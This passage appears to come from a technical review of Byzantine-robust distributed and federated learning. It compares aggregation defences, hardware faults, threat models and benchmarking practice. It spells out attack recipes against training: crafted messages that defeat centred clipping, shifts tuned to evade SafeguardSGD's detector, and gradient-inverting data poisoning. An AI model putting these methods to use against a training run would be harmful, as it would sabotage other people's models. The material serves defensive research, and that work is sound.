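Large values of J are rare but get more weight, so on average the result is nearly as accurate as if every round had used a very large sample. The expected computation per round grows only with the logarithm of T. If the set of Byzantine machines changes only between rounds, the guarantee is as good as for a fixed set. If it changes during rounds, DynaBRO can tolerate about √T such rounds before its convergence slows.

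In the MNIST test, DynaBRO's accuracy stayed stable even when the set of Byzantine workers changed every five rounds. On CIFAR-10, workers became Byzantine at random for a limited time. Momentum did slightly better when few workers were faulty at once, and DynaBRO did much better when many were, including in rounds with a faulty majority. The proof assumes that all workers draw on the same data and that sampling noise has a fixed upper limit. The experiments left out the check on b and c.

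### Too many faulty devices in one round

The limit f applies to the workers whose messages the server receives, and in federated learning these are often a small sample. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, calculate how often such a sample exceeds a rule's limit although the whole population is well below it. If k of N devices take part at random and f of the N are faulty, the chance that exactly i faulty ones take part is

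C(f, i) · C(N − f, k − i) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

If ten of 100 devices are faulty and ten devices chosen at random take part in each round, at least half the participants are faulty in about one round in 1,500. The chance that this happens at least once in W independent rounds is 1 − (1 − P)^W, where P is the probability for a single round. That chance is 49% for 1,000 rounds and 99.9% for 10,000. With only five participants per round, a faulty majority appears in about one round in 150. With ten participants, Krum can tolerate only three faulty ones, and four or more appear in about one round in 120.

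Maric and Abbas stress that training does not necessarily fail when the limit is exceeded. Four devices with small hardware errors would hardly affect Krum's choice, whereas four coordinated attackers might control it. They suggest that the server wait or skip a round when too few devices respond. Their formula assumes that rounds are independent, which is wrong for satellites that come into view on a regular schedule.

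Attackers can do better than chance by choosing when to take part. If the ten faulty devices are always available and the 90 honest ones are available only 10% of the time, a typical round includes ten faulty devices and nine honest ones, which gives the faulty devices a majority even though they are only a tenth of the population.

### Faults that no aggregation rule can repair

An aggregation rule can only correct errors in the vectors it receives. If a bit flips in the server's copy of the model after the update, the server sends the same wrong model to every worker in the next round. Each honest worker then computes a correct gradient for that wrong model. These gradients agree with one another about as well as usual, so there is no outlier for the rule to remove.

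Training can repair a small error of this kind, because later updates move the model downhill from wherever it is. If each step removes 1% of the remaining distance to the minimum, an error of 1 shrinks below 0.01 in about 460 rounds. But a flip in the top exponent bit can turn a parameter of 0.01 into 3.4 × 10³⁶. Every honest worker may then send infinity or NaN, and no way of combining those vectors gives a useful update.

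Voting can protect the server, although it does not work for the workers' gradients. If the software fixes the order of operations, three machines that apply the same rule to the same vectors should get identical results, so two healthy machines can outvote a broken one. However, a Byzantine worker could send each machine a different vector, so the machines would first have to agree on what they had received, which is the original Byzantine generals problem.

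The model also excludes faults shared by the workers. If they all run the same faulty program, all n vectors are wrong. Large models are often split across several chips that exchange intermediate results, so one chip's error can spread to the rest of its group, and the whole group acts as one worker. If 16,000 GPUs form 125 such groups, one bad GPU can spoil one gradient in 125 rather than one in 16,000. That fraction is still far below one half, but a run with only three or four groups has too few workers for Krum even with f = 1.

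Some protections against hardware faults don't compare workers, so they work even when there is only one. Altenbernd and colleagues check for updates that look harmful and repeat the latest training step when they find one. This largely repaired the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. The full protection system of Xia and colleagues, another example, adds 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time.

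Repeating a step helps only if the fault does not recur. If a chip fails every time, it has to be replaced or a different machine has to repeat the step. Repetition does not stop an attacker, who can send the same false gradient again.

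## Which defences hold against crafted attacks, and what do they cost?

Crafted attacks rely on small shifts that go unnoticed and add up over time. Each defence below reduces the sampling noise that hides these shifts, limits how far an attacker can move the result, makes it harder to repeat a shift unnoticed, reduces the differences between honest workers, or lets the server check gradients.

### Averaging each worker's gradients over time

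With worker momentum, each honest worker i keeps a running average mᵢ of its gradients and sends that instead of its latest gradient vᵢ:

mᵢ ← β·mᵢ + (1 − β)·vᵢ

The factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade from the average. If the noise in each gradient is independent, its variance in the average settles at (1 − β)/(1 + β) times its variance in a single gradient. That ratio is 1/19 for β = 0.9 and 1/199 for β = 0.99, so the spread among honest workers falls to 23% or 7% of σ. The A Little Is Enough attack hides a shift inside that spread. Averaging doesn't shrink a shift that always points the same way, so with β = 0.99 the shift must be 14 times smaller than without averaging to stay hidden.

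Momentum can greatly improve accuracy under attack. In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. With the trimmed mean as the defence, the classifier's accuracy under the A Little Is Enough attack was 49.6% without momentum and 82.9% with momentum (β = 0.99).

Momentum also has a theoretical guarantee that no memoryless rule can have. When workers have similar data, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient length after T rounds is at most on the order of

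σ·√((1 + f)/(nT)),

which goes to zero as training continues. The price is speed. To bring this bound down to a given level takes about 1 + f times as many rounds as with no Byzantine workers, or eleven times as many when f = 10, ignoring constants. The proof also needs smaller steps as β grows, because the average lags behind a model that keeps moving.

Momentum alone does not protect against a huge random value and prolongs the damage, unless the worker limits the size of each gradient before averaging it.

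### Limiting each worker's pull

Centred clipping, also from Karimireddy and colleagues, starts from the previous round's result r and lets each worker move it only a limited distance:

new result = r + (1/n) Σᵢ (mᵢ − r) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − r‖)

The server calculates each message's difference from r and shortens any difference longer than τ to length τ. It then adds the average difference to r, so one worker can move the result by at most τ/n. For the earlier messages 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −1000, with r = 1.0 and τ = 0.5, the differences after shortening are −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.5. The result is 0.94, while the mean of the honest messages is 1.05.

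Clipping handles a huge random value with almost no extra computation, provided the value is finite. For an infinite entry, the formula multiplies infinity by zero and gives NaN, so the server has to discard such messages first. The computation grows in proportion to n, while Krum compares every pair of workers. The server doesn't need to know f, but it has to choose the clipping threshold τ.

The original proof for clipping covers only up to 10% Byzantine workers, and it bounds the squared error by 4,000 × f/n times the mean squared distance between honest messages. At 10%, the bound is 400 times that mean, which is too loose to predict anything useful. Clipping alone also fails against small repeated shifts, because r records what the server did last time but not what each worker sent, so clipping needs worker momentum as well.

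### The attack on centred clipping

Momentum combined with centred clipping did best in almost all of Karimireddy and colleagues' tests, but those tests used attacks designed for other rules. A Little Is Enough places its vector near the current honest mean, whereas centred clipping measures distance from r. When the server clips such a message, what remains includes some of the honest workers' movement since the last round, which helps training.

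Özfatura and colleagues moved the attack to r itself. Workers can work out r from the last change in the model and the learning rate. Each Byzantine worker then does the following:

1. It forms a target from 90% of r and 10% of the current honest mean.
2. It takes the vector of all ones and removes the part that lies along the target, which leaves a perpendicular direction.
3. It scales that direction to length 1 and sends r plus the result.

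With τ = 1, clipping does not change this message. Momentum makes r change slowly, so the perpendicular direction also changes slowly and the pushes add up. The honest messages even looked more suspicious than the malicious ones because they were less aligned with r. With β = 0.99, the average cosine similarity to r was 0.04 for the honest workers' mean and 0.27 for the attackers' message.

As a rough calculation, suppose five attackers each pull with length τ and 20 honest workers pull back. If the honest messages lie within τ of r, the result settles about τ/4 from their mean. If they lie further out, clipping weakens their pull too, and the error grows to about a quarter of their typical distance from r.

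The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-10 with similar data and five of 25 workers Byzantine.

| Rule | A Little Is Enough, no momentum | A Little Is Enough, β = 0.99 | New attack, no momentum | New attack, β = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trimmed mean | 49.6% | 82.9% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| Geometric median | 31.9% | 72.3% | 37.8% | 52.6% |
| Centred clipping, τ = 0.1 | 40.7% | 80.1% | 20.3% | 64.8% |
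| Centred clipping, τ = 1 | 36.9% | 84.6% | 22.8% | 48.9% |

With β = 0.99 and τ = 1, centred clipping goes from the best result in its column to the worst. Momentum still helps every rule against the new attack, but the gain is much smaller than against A Little Is Enough, except for centred clipping with τ = 0.1. The attackers in these runs knew the honest mean, but a version of the attack that used only r was also quite effective.

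The choice of τ also matters. Karimireddy and colleagues found similar accuracy for values from 0.1 to 1,000 in tests without momentum, but Özfatura and colleagues found that with τ = 0.1 and β = 0.99, the model failed to train properly on unevenly divided data even with no attacker.

Their repair makes the reference point harder to predict. The server sorts workers by how closely their messages align with r and forms small groups that mix workers with different degrees of alignment. It then clips one group's average at a time, updating the reference after each. With β = 0.9, this brought accuracy close to the attack-free level. They did not test an attack designed for the repair, so the repair may have the same problem as centred clipping.

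### Adding up each worker's deviations

These attacks depend on pushing the same way in every round. When Özfatura and colleagues reversed the sign of A Little Is Enough's shift every other round, the trimmed mean trained normally. SafeguardSGD, from *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, looks for this consistency directly:

1. For each worker, the server adds up its gradients over a window of many rounds.
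2. It finds a worker whose sum is close to those of more than half the workers.
3. It removes every worker whose sum is too far from that one.
4. It averages the gradients of the workers it still trusts.

A constant bias in a sum of t gradients grows like t, faster than random errors, which grow like √t. In the test of A Little Is Enough, the attackers shifted each coordinate by 0.3 standard deviations. After 100 rounds, these shifts add up to 30 standard deviations, compared with about 10 for an honest worker's random errors. A Byzantine sum should then be about 2.2 times as far from an honest sum as two honest sums are from each other. This fits well with the measured distances, which were at least 12.5 between a Byzantine and an honest worker and 5.3 to 6.3 between honest workers.

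The test used CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. The table gives the best accuracy over three learning rates. Training on the honest workers alone reached 91.7%. Krum cannot tolerate four Byzantine workers out of ten, so its column shows results with three.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Krum | Zeno |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A Little Is Enough | 91.8% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 22.4% | 33.4% |
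| Sign flipping | 92.1% | 22.0% | 59.7% | 70.9% | 22.4% |
| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | 91.4% | 29.4% | 74.4% | 79.3% | 77.3% |
| Reversed gradients × 0.6 | 89.3% | 21.4% | 23.1% | 28.7% | 74.5% |

SafeguardSGD detected all the sign-flipping workers within 150 rounds, less than a third of one pass through the data. The undefended mean reached 81.4% accuracy in this test and beat every older rule. If each honest gradient is roughly g, six honest gradients and four reversed ones average to 0.2g, which still points in the honest direction, whereas Krum and the version of the geometric median used here each return a single worker's noisy vector.

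The last row shows an attack designed against SafeguardSGD. Multiplying the reversed gradient by 0.6 kept all four attackers just below the detection threshold. Accuracy fell only slightly on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 68.0% to 60.0%. At 0.7, the server caught some of the attackers and accuracy was higher than at 0.6.

The length of the window over which a defence adds up deviations also matters. An earlier algorithm by some of the same researchers added them up over all of training, so four of ten workers could behave honestly for most of the run and then send −5 times their gradients for five passes through the data without exceeding an honest worker's total. Sending such gradients early in training turned the model's parameters into NaN within one pass.

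SafeguardSGD has three main costs:

- **Memory.** The main version uses two windows, so the server stores two sums per worker. With 100 workers and a billion parameters in 32-bit numbers, that takes 800 GB.
- **Similar data.** If honest workers have different data, their sums also drift apart in proportion to t, and the server may remove the ones with unusual data.
- **Fixed identities.** Attackers who keep switching machines can avoid building up a large sum on any of them.

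The printed algorithm also doesn't stop a single huge value in time, because it uses the gradient in the current update and removes the sender only from the next round. The paper suggests an extra check on single gradients, which would prevent this. Removal also shuts out a machine that fails only once, unless every worker is let back in after six passes through the data. In the paper's test of this change, accuracy stayed high under the A Little Is Enough attack.

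### Making honest workers look more alike

When honest workers have different data, their gradients differ even without noise, and momentum can't average out these differences. Bucketing and mixing reduce them before the server applies a robust rule.

In bucketing, the server shuffles the messages, splits them into groups of s and averages each group. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* proves that this reduces the expected squared distance between honest inputs by a factor of s. However, one Byzantine message can corrupt its group's average, so the Byzantine share can grow by a factor of s. If five of 25 workers are Byzantine, splitting the messages into pairs gives 13 groups, up to five of which are corrupted. Groups of three reduce the total to nine, so five corrupted groups would be a majority.

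Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each message with the average of the n − f messages nearest to it, including itself. The number of messages stays at n, so the Byzantine share doesn't grow.

The mimic attack described earlier shows the difference mixing makes. Ten honest workers send +1, ten send −1, and five Byzantine workers copy +1, so the median is +1 although the honest mean is 0. Mixing replaces each +1 with the average of fifteen +1s and five −1s, which is 0.5, and each −1 with the average of ten +1s and ten −1s, which is 0. The median is then 0.5, which halves the error from 1 to 0.5.

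Random pairs would do even better here, since most rounds would give a median of 0. But an unlucky shuffle can group similar values together, and then bucketing barely reduces the disagreement. *Fixing by Mixing* points out that attackers can do the most damage in those rounds. In its experiments, mixing estimated the honest mean more accurately than bucketing throughout training. Mixing takes more computation, because the server has to compare every pair of workers, and it needs a value for f.

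Both methods rely on the aggregation rule that follows to remove bad values, because a value of −1000 still dominates its bucket or its own mixed message.

### Computing every gradient several times

In all the defences so far, the server guesses which messages are wrong by comparing them with one another. If the server controls the data, it can check the messages instead. In *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018), the server divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1 and gives every worker in a group the same examples. It takes a majority vote within each group and adds up the winning gradients. Since at most f workers are Byzantine, the correct gradient always wins the vote, and the final model is identical to one trained without any Byzantine workers.

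Chen and colleagues tested DRACO only against crude attacks, such as a vector with −100 in every entry, but the choice of attack hardly matters because the vote gives the same answer whatever the losing workers send. It removes a huge random value, an infinity or a 1% hardware error equally well, whereas no statistical rule can reliably remove the 1% error. However, the honest workers' copies must match bit for bit, so the software has to fix the order of every operation.

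The defence requires workers to repeat each other's computations. The paper proves that exact recovery needs at least 2f + 1 copies of each gradient on average, where f is the number of Byzantine workers. One Byzantine worker therefore triples the computation, and 20 out of 100 would multiply it by 41.

In a test with 45 workers, five of them Byzantine, one round of training ResNet-152 took the following times in seconds.

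| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and combining | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain mean | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| DRACO with majority votes | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68.2 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 253.8 |

DRACO took only 2.3 times as long as the plain mean because communication was slow. On a fast network, the roughly thirteenfold increase in computation would account for most of the running time. The comparison with the geometric median also depends heavily on the software used to compute the median, since faster approximations exist.

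DRACO makes no assumption about how honest gradients are distributed, but it requires several workers to hold the same examples, so it cannot be used when data must stay on people's own devices.

### The error that remains

If the server can't repeat the work and honest workers have different data, no algorithm can remove the error completely, because a Byzantine worker can behave just like an honest one with unusual data.

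As before, the mean squared distance of honest gradients from their average g is at most G² + B²‖g‖², μ is the curvature of the loss, and κ is the aggregation rule's robustness coefficient. Here σ² is the mean squared length of an honest gradient's sampling error.

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) compares two limits on how far the final loss stays above its minimum. For any algorithm, some problem exists where the gap is at least

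(G²/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f).

For gradient descent with exact gradients and a rule with κB² below 1, the gap eventually falls to at most

κG² / (μ(1 − κB²)).

Suppose three of 20 workers are Byzantine, with G² = 1, B² = 0.5 and μ = 1. The lower limit is then 0.03. For the paper's rule, which is closely related to centred clipping, κ is at most 2f/(n − 3f), or 0.55 here, which gives an upper limit of 0.75. When f/n is small, both limits grow in proportion to it, but the upper limit is still about 16 times the lower.

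The choice of rule matters because it affects κ. For the same 20 workers, Bareilles and colleagues prove that κ is at least 0.21 for any rule, at least 0.86 for MultiKrum when it averages n − f vectors, and at least 1.13 for Krum.

Sampling noise adds to the error unless the workers use momentum. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) gives these levels, ignoring constant factors, below which its guarantees on the average squared gradient length do not go:

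- without momentum, κ(G² + σ²) / (1 − κB²);
- with momentum, κG² / (1 − κB²).

With the numbers above and σ² = 10, the first is 8.25 and the second is 0.75. The paper also proves matching lower bounds for both, again for the artificial worst-case rule described earlier.

Bolatov and colleagues find a similar floor for a method that combines momentum with updates of fixed length. In the limit, the gradient's length is at most 4κG, where κ is defined on unsquared distances. The fixed length also stops a huge value from causing a huge step, though the value can still set the step's direction if the aggregation rule lets it through.

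### What robustness costs

A huge random value is cheap to stop, and exact protection against anything at all is the most expensive.

| Defence | Does it stop one huge value? | Main extra cost | What someone must set or know | Data of honest workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worker momentum | No | Slower response to change | β | Should be similar |
| Centred clipping | Yes, if finite | Very little | τ | May differ somewhat |
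| SafeguardSGD | Only with an extra check | Two stored sums per worker | Windows and thresholds | Must be similar |
| Bucketing | Only with a robust rule | Larger Byzantine share | s | May differ |
| Mixing | Only with a robust rule | Comparing all pairs | f | May differ |
| DRACO | Yes | 2f + 1 times the computation | f | Server must be able to share it |

Most robust rules also make training worse when nobody attacks. According to *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, the squared error of any rule that tolerates f Byzantine workers out of n can reach at least f/(n − f) of the spread even if all workers are honest, or about 18% for f = 3 and n = 20. In the paper's MNIST tests without attacks, Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median did noticeably worse than the plain mean when the workers had very different data, and momentum made little difference. When the data were similar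 but each gradient came from a single image, momentum closed most of the gap between them and the plain mean.

Adding workers doesn't necessarily bring the median closer to the mean. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of honest values drawn from a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. The median of a million such values is still about 1.26. They saw the same effect on an MNIST set in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. Even with no attacker, models trained with the median, the geometric median or Krum learned only the two most common digits. Centred clipping was unaffected.

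## Which threat model fits which real system?

Most robust rules reduce accuracy or add computing time even when nobody attacks, so they make sense only where the failures they stop can happen. A company that trains on its own GPUs mostly faces faulty chips. An app that learns from its users' phones, or a project that accepts volunteers over the internet, relies on machines that somebody else controls.

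### Inside one company's data centre

The operator owns the machines and the data, so it can test a machine before using it and repeat any computation it doubts. Ma and colleagues describe the testing routine at the cloud platform that supplied their faulty machines. The platform first stress-tests the communication links and computing units of each newly installed machine. It then has the machine train a small language model and compares the output with results computed in advance. Any difference points to a fault. The platform tests the machine again whenever a customer returns it.

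But these tests can run only while no customer is using the machine, and a large training run can last months. Some of the faulty machines passed the tests at first and began to fail only after customers had trained on them.

Operators therefore need checks during the run as well. The usual response to a suspected fault is to pause, look for the faulty machine and return to a saved copy of the model, which throws away all the work since that copy. Altenbernd and colleagues repeat only the latest step. Their detector watches the size of the parameter update and the length of the gradient before clipping. At the setting they chose, it raises an alarm when

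change in update size > 20 × (usual change) / √(rise in gradient length).

If the gradient's length rises by 4, the detector raises an alarm only when the update size changes by more than ten times the usual amount. If the length rises by 100, twice the usual amount is enough. An infinite or undefined length always triggers an alarm. In the largest model tested, the loss after 10,000 steps was 3.26 without faults, 3.34 with faults, and 3.26 with faults when the system repeated suspicious steps. The detector slowed training by about 1%. But the researchers switched the fault off during each repeat, so the test doesn't cover chips that fail twice in a row.

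This check suits accidents because many hardware errors come in bursts. A burst makes one step differ sharply from the last, and repeating the step will probably give a different answer. An attacker who adds the same small shift in every round causes no jump, so the check does not detect it.

Another check compares checksums (short codes computed from the parameters) across the many copies of the model that a large run keeps. The copies should stay identical, so a differing checksum reveals a machine whose copy has changed. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that this check misses errors made while computing a gradient. Those errors enter the common average, so every copy receives the same wrong update.

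A second machine has to recompute a gradient to catch an error in it, and doing this for every worker would double the computation. To use less computation, one spare machine could recheck one random worker at each step. With 1,000 workers, it would take about 1,000 steps on average to catch a worker that always errs, and about 100,000 to catch one that errs in one step out of 100.

Recomputing also exposes a worker that deliberately sends false results, as long as the worker can't predict when it will be checked. But someone who breaks into a data centre may attack the server instead, because changing its copy of the model does more damage and no aggregation rule can prevent it.

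### Users' phones

In federated learning, the server cannot see the workers' data or repeat their computations, so it has to evaluate the messages they send. Researchers disagree about how strong a defence it needs.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that researchers have assumed attackers who could hardly exist. Two of them had tested their own Min-Max attack with 20% of workers corrupted. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic limit at 0.01% of phones for an attacker who controls what a phone sends, and 0.1% for one who can only change the data on it.

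Their main argument is cost. At their price of about $25 per phone, buying 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and buying 25% would cost over $6 billion. The attacker would also have to evade malware detection and keep up with changes to the app. With the same access, the attacker could steal passwords or commit bank fraud instead.

The low percentages matter even more because the server picks only a few phones per round. If it picks 50 and 0.01% of all phones are corrupted, a corrupted phone takes part in about one round in 200. If 20% are corrupted, about ten take part in every round.

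This attacker still knows the aggregation rule and the data on its own phones. If it controls what those phones send, it also knows the current model whenever the server picks one of them. It doesn't know the other users' data. The table shows the accuracy of models trained with the plain mean.

| Data | No attack | 0.1% of clients alter their data | 0.01% of clients alter their messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
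| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even the mean is "highly robust" in practice. This seems inconsistent with a loss of ten points on FEMNIST from one client in 10,000, since in the same paper they call a smaller drop, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a commercial service.

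Their case for defences that need little computation is much better. With 1% of clients corrupted, robust rules lost less than one percentage point of accuracy in most settings. They found that norm bounding, which shortens any update longer than a fixed limit and then takes the mean, protected equally well.

The percentages come from surveys and discussions with experts, not counts of real attacks. An attacker who finds a security hole in a popular app could take over many phones without buying any, as Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves mention. This is the main reason for wanting worst-case guarantees. Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) write in *GISKARD* that the error of a rule with such a guarantee stays bounded "regardless of the attacker knowledge and attack strategies".

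But someone still has to estimate f, and the price of a botnet doesn't help predict how many workers could fail by accident. A faulty app update could make every phone of one model send wrong gradients on the same day, and those phones might be far more than 0.01% of the total.

When the participants are banks or hospitals, there are at most about 100 of them, so one corrupted participant makes up at least 1% of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that altered data had no effect in this setting, even when updates were combined by taking their mean. They consider altered messages unlikely because the participants are bound by contract and maintain their software professionally, but this is a judgement about institutions that training experiments cannot confirm.

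### Wrong data, correctly computed messages

An attacker may control a worker's data but not its software. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a large organisation's spam filter. Some users mark spam as legitimate, and the program on their machines computes a correct gradient from the wrong labels.

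Under certain conditions, the plain mean handles poisoned labels better than robust rules do. Let H be the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average g, and let P be the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and g. With exact gradients, f poisoned workers out of n move the mean by at most (f/n)·P. P is bounded because a wrong label can change the gradient only by a limited amount. If honest workers have very different data, H is about as large as P.

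Peng and colleagues compare the squared gradient length that remains after long training. It is of the order of (f/n)²H² for the mean, (f/n)²H²/(1 − 2f/n)² for the trimmed mean and (f/n)H² for centred clipping. Ignoring constants, the errors are 0.01H², 0.016H² and 0.1H² when one worker in ten is poisoned. When four in ten are poisoned, the error is 0.16H² for the mean and 4H² for the trimmed mean.

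In the experiments, one of ten workers had wrong labels. When each worker held all the images of one class, the mean was the most accurate rule on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though it was less accurate than without an attack. Some loss was unavoidable because the poisoned worker held the only images of its class. A robust rule can lose more accuracy by discarding an honest worker that holds the only images of another class.

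The result reversed when the data was divided at random. For a simple linear classifier on MNIST, the mean was clearly worse than the robust rules. For neural networks, most rules came close to the accuracy reached without an attack. The theory also fails if a worker can send any message, because P then has no limit.

Wrong labels are a mild form of data poisoning. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, built a much stronger one in three steps:

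1. The attacker works out a harmful gradient, as if it could send one directly.
2. It searches for an input and a label whose correctly computed gradient is as close as possible to the harmful one.
3. It adds these to the training data, and repeats the process at the next step.

A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than a typical network has parameters, so the match is imperfect. The attack was weaker overall than sending the gradients directly, but it could still reduce a neural network to random guessing with as little as 1% of the data poisoned.

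This doesn't refute the low estimates for phones, because the attacker needs the current model at every step. Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss an attacker who has that access but can't alter messages as unrealistic, since anyone with the access could also alter the messages. Such an attacker becomes realistic if something stops workers from altering their messages.

### What proofs of honest computation would prevent

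Such protection would be worth having if false messages did more harm than the worst possible data. Earlier theory found that the two raise the training loss by similar amounts. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization under Byzantine & Poisoning Attacks*, instead studied the generalisation error, the difference between the loss on new data and the training loss.

They bound this error through stability, which measures how much the loss on any single example can change when one honest worker's training example is changed and the model is retrained. A method that is very sensitive to one example is likely to do worse on new data. Misbehaving workers can increase this sensitivity, because a small change in one honest gradient may alter which gradients the server keeps.

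Their main results for convex losses use a rule that averages the n − f gradients that agree most closely in direction. Poisoned data add instability in proportion to

f/(n − f),

while Byzantine messages add at most

2√(f/(n − f)) × (1 + f/(n − 2f)),

multiplied by the same factor. With one misbehaving worker out of 15, the values are 0.07 and 0.58. With seven, they are 0.88 and 15.

Boudou and colleagues proved that the formula for poisoned data is tight up to a constant. For Byzantine messages they have only an upper limit, so the formulas alone don't establish a gap. The direct evidence is a numerical test with 15 workers on a problem they constructed for the proof. Byzantine workers imitated the best data-poisoning attack in the first round, then pushed the model further in the same direction, keeping their messages just close enough for the server to accept. This caused more instability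 and a larger generalisation error than the best poisoning attack. Byzantine workers can therefore do strictly more harm, but the test is weak evidence of how much more they would do to a large neural network.

The paper recommends zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. Each worker first commits to a dataset, which fixes the data while keeping them secret. With every message, the worker proves that the data lie in a permitted range and that it computed the message correctly from them. A worker could no longer send −1000, or a crafted shift, unless its data produced that gradient. The check should also reject a gradient that a faulty chip computed incorrectly.

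The commitment would also stop the attack by Bouaziz and colleagues in the form they tested, because a worker couldn't swap in new images at each step. But it can't show that the data are correct. If a user labels spam as legitimate before committing to the dataset, every later proof is still valid. The server therefore still has to tolerate bad data, and Boudou and colleagues recommend combining the proofs with a robust rule. However, results from Peng and colleagues suggest that the plain mean may work better with the proofs than a robust rule when labels are wrong and the workers' data differ greatly.

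### Volunteers over the internet

An open project lets strangers join and may have no server that everyone trusts. GISKARD is a recent protocol for training without a trusted server. The participants jointly compute the median of each coordinate through a series of yes-or-no questions.

Suppose four honest participants hold 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, a fifth is Byzantine, and the search covers the range from −2 to 2. Each participant first answers whether its value is at most 0. All four honest ones answer no, so the median must be higher. The next question is whether the value is at most 1. Two honest participants answer yes, and the Byzantine one can tip the result either way. Each later question halves the remaining range. However the Byzantine participant votes, the search ends between 1.0 and 1.1, because all it can contribute is one vote per question. (The real protocol also adds random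 noise to each count for privacy.)

Small committees count the votes without seeing them individually. Touat and colleagues tested the method with up to a million participants, and it cut the busiest participant's communication almost a thousandfold compared with the closest alternative. The method has the same weaknesses as the coordinate-wise median, including vulnerability to small coordinated shifts.

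Its assumptions are harder to meet in an open project. Fewer than a quarter of the participants may be Byzantine, the attacker must choose them before the protocol starts, and every participant needs a verified cryptographic identity. If joining is free, one person can register many times (a Sybil attack). A project with 300 honest volunteers reaches the limit of one quarter once somebody adds 100 fake accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues also exclude such attacks, arguing that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix that before it deploys federated learning.

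Volunteer projects often train on public data, so participants can recompute each other's gradients, which phone users' private data would prevent. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) has randomly chosen participants do these checks, and the group bans anyone it catches cheating. If each participant has a 5% chance of being checked in any round, someone who cheats in every round has only a 0.6% chance of lasting 100 rounds. Random checks work well against small shifts, which need many rounds to do harm.

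Recomputing a result can't distinguish a cheat from a volunteer with a faulty GPU, so a ban may exclude both. Different types of GPU may also round numbers differently. A project that accepts small mismatches for this reason leaves an attacker some room to hide a shift in the results it submits.

### Testing a defence for the system that will use it

Public software libraries make it easy to run standard attacks, but those attacks represent hardware faults poorly. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) names hardware failure as one cause of Byzantine behaviour. It describes sign flipping, label flipping and the two attacks of 2019, including versions that tune their strength to the server's rule. The library's online documentation adds *Infinity*, which sets every entry of the message to infinity, and C4DT's *ByzFL* page lists the mimic attack. None of these attacks flips individual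 bits. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022) ran about 1,500 trials with another library, *Blades*, whose documented attacks include random noise, label flipping, sign flipping and the 2019 pair.

A single test can reveal little about an aggregation rule, as a small example in the ByzFL documentation shows. Three honest workers send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), a fourth flips signs, and the trimmed mean returns (2.5, 3.5, 4.5) instead of the honest mean, (4, 5, 6). The output would be the same if the fourth worker had sent −1000 in every entry, so running that second test would add no information about this rule.

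The library's summary score can also hide a collapse late in training. For each attack, the library takes the highest test accuracy the model reached at any point in training, then reports the lowest of these figures. A model that reached 90% under every attack and later fell to 10% would still score 90%.

A more informative test would go as follows:

1. **Name the assumed failure.** Give the number of faulty workers, how long each fault lasts and whether it can move between machines. "One GPU in 10,000 with occasional errors" and "ten phones that coordinate their messages" call for different experiments.
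2. **Simulate hardware faults at the bit level.** The flips should occur inside the computation, as in the experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, rather than in the finished message. The test should use the real system's number format and include faults that recur.
3. **Fit the attacks to the deployed rule.** The attacker should run the server's whole procedure, including any clipping or mixing, and look for harmful directions as well as large distances. It also helps to combine failures and to give the rule a wrong value of f. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) does both. In one test, six Byzantine workers each use a different attack. In another, the rules receive the highest possible number of Byzantine workers instead of the true one, and the trimmed mean and Krum then do poorly under some attacks.
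4. **Report results without an attack.** These should include the plain mean, to show what the defence costs, and the accuracy at the end of training as well as the best. Tuning the learning rate separately for each attack would make a defence look better than it is, because an operator doesn't know which attack is coming.
5. **State which powers the attacker lacked.** In the main tests of *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), which studies a newer training method, attackers see the honest messages but can't try out messages on the server's rule. A separate test gives them that ability. The paper also notes that with 25 workers, its nominal Byzantine shares of 10% and 30% are really 8% and 32%.
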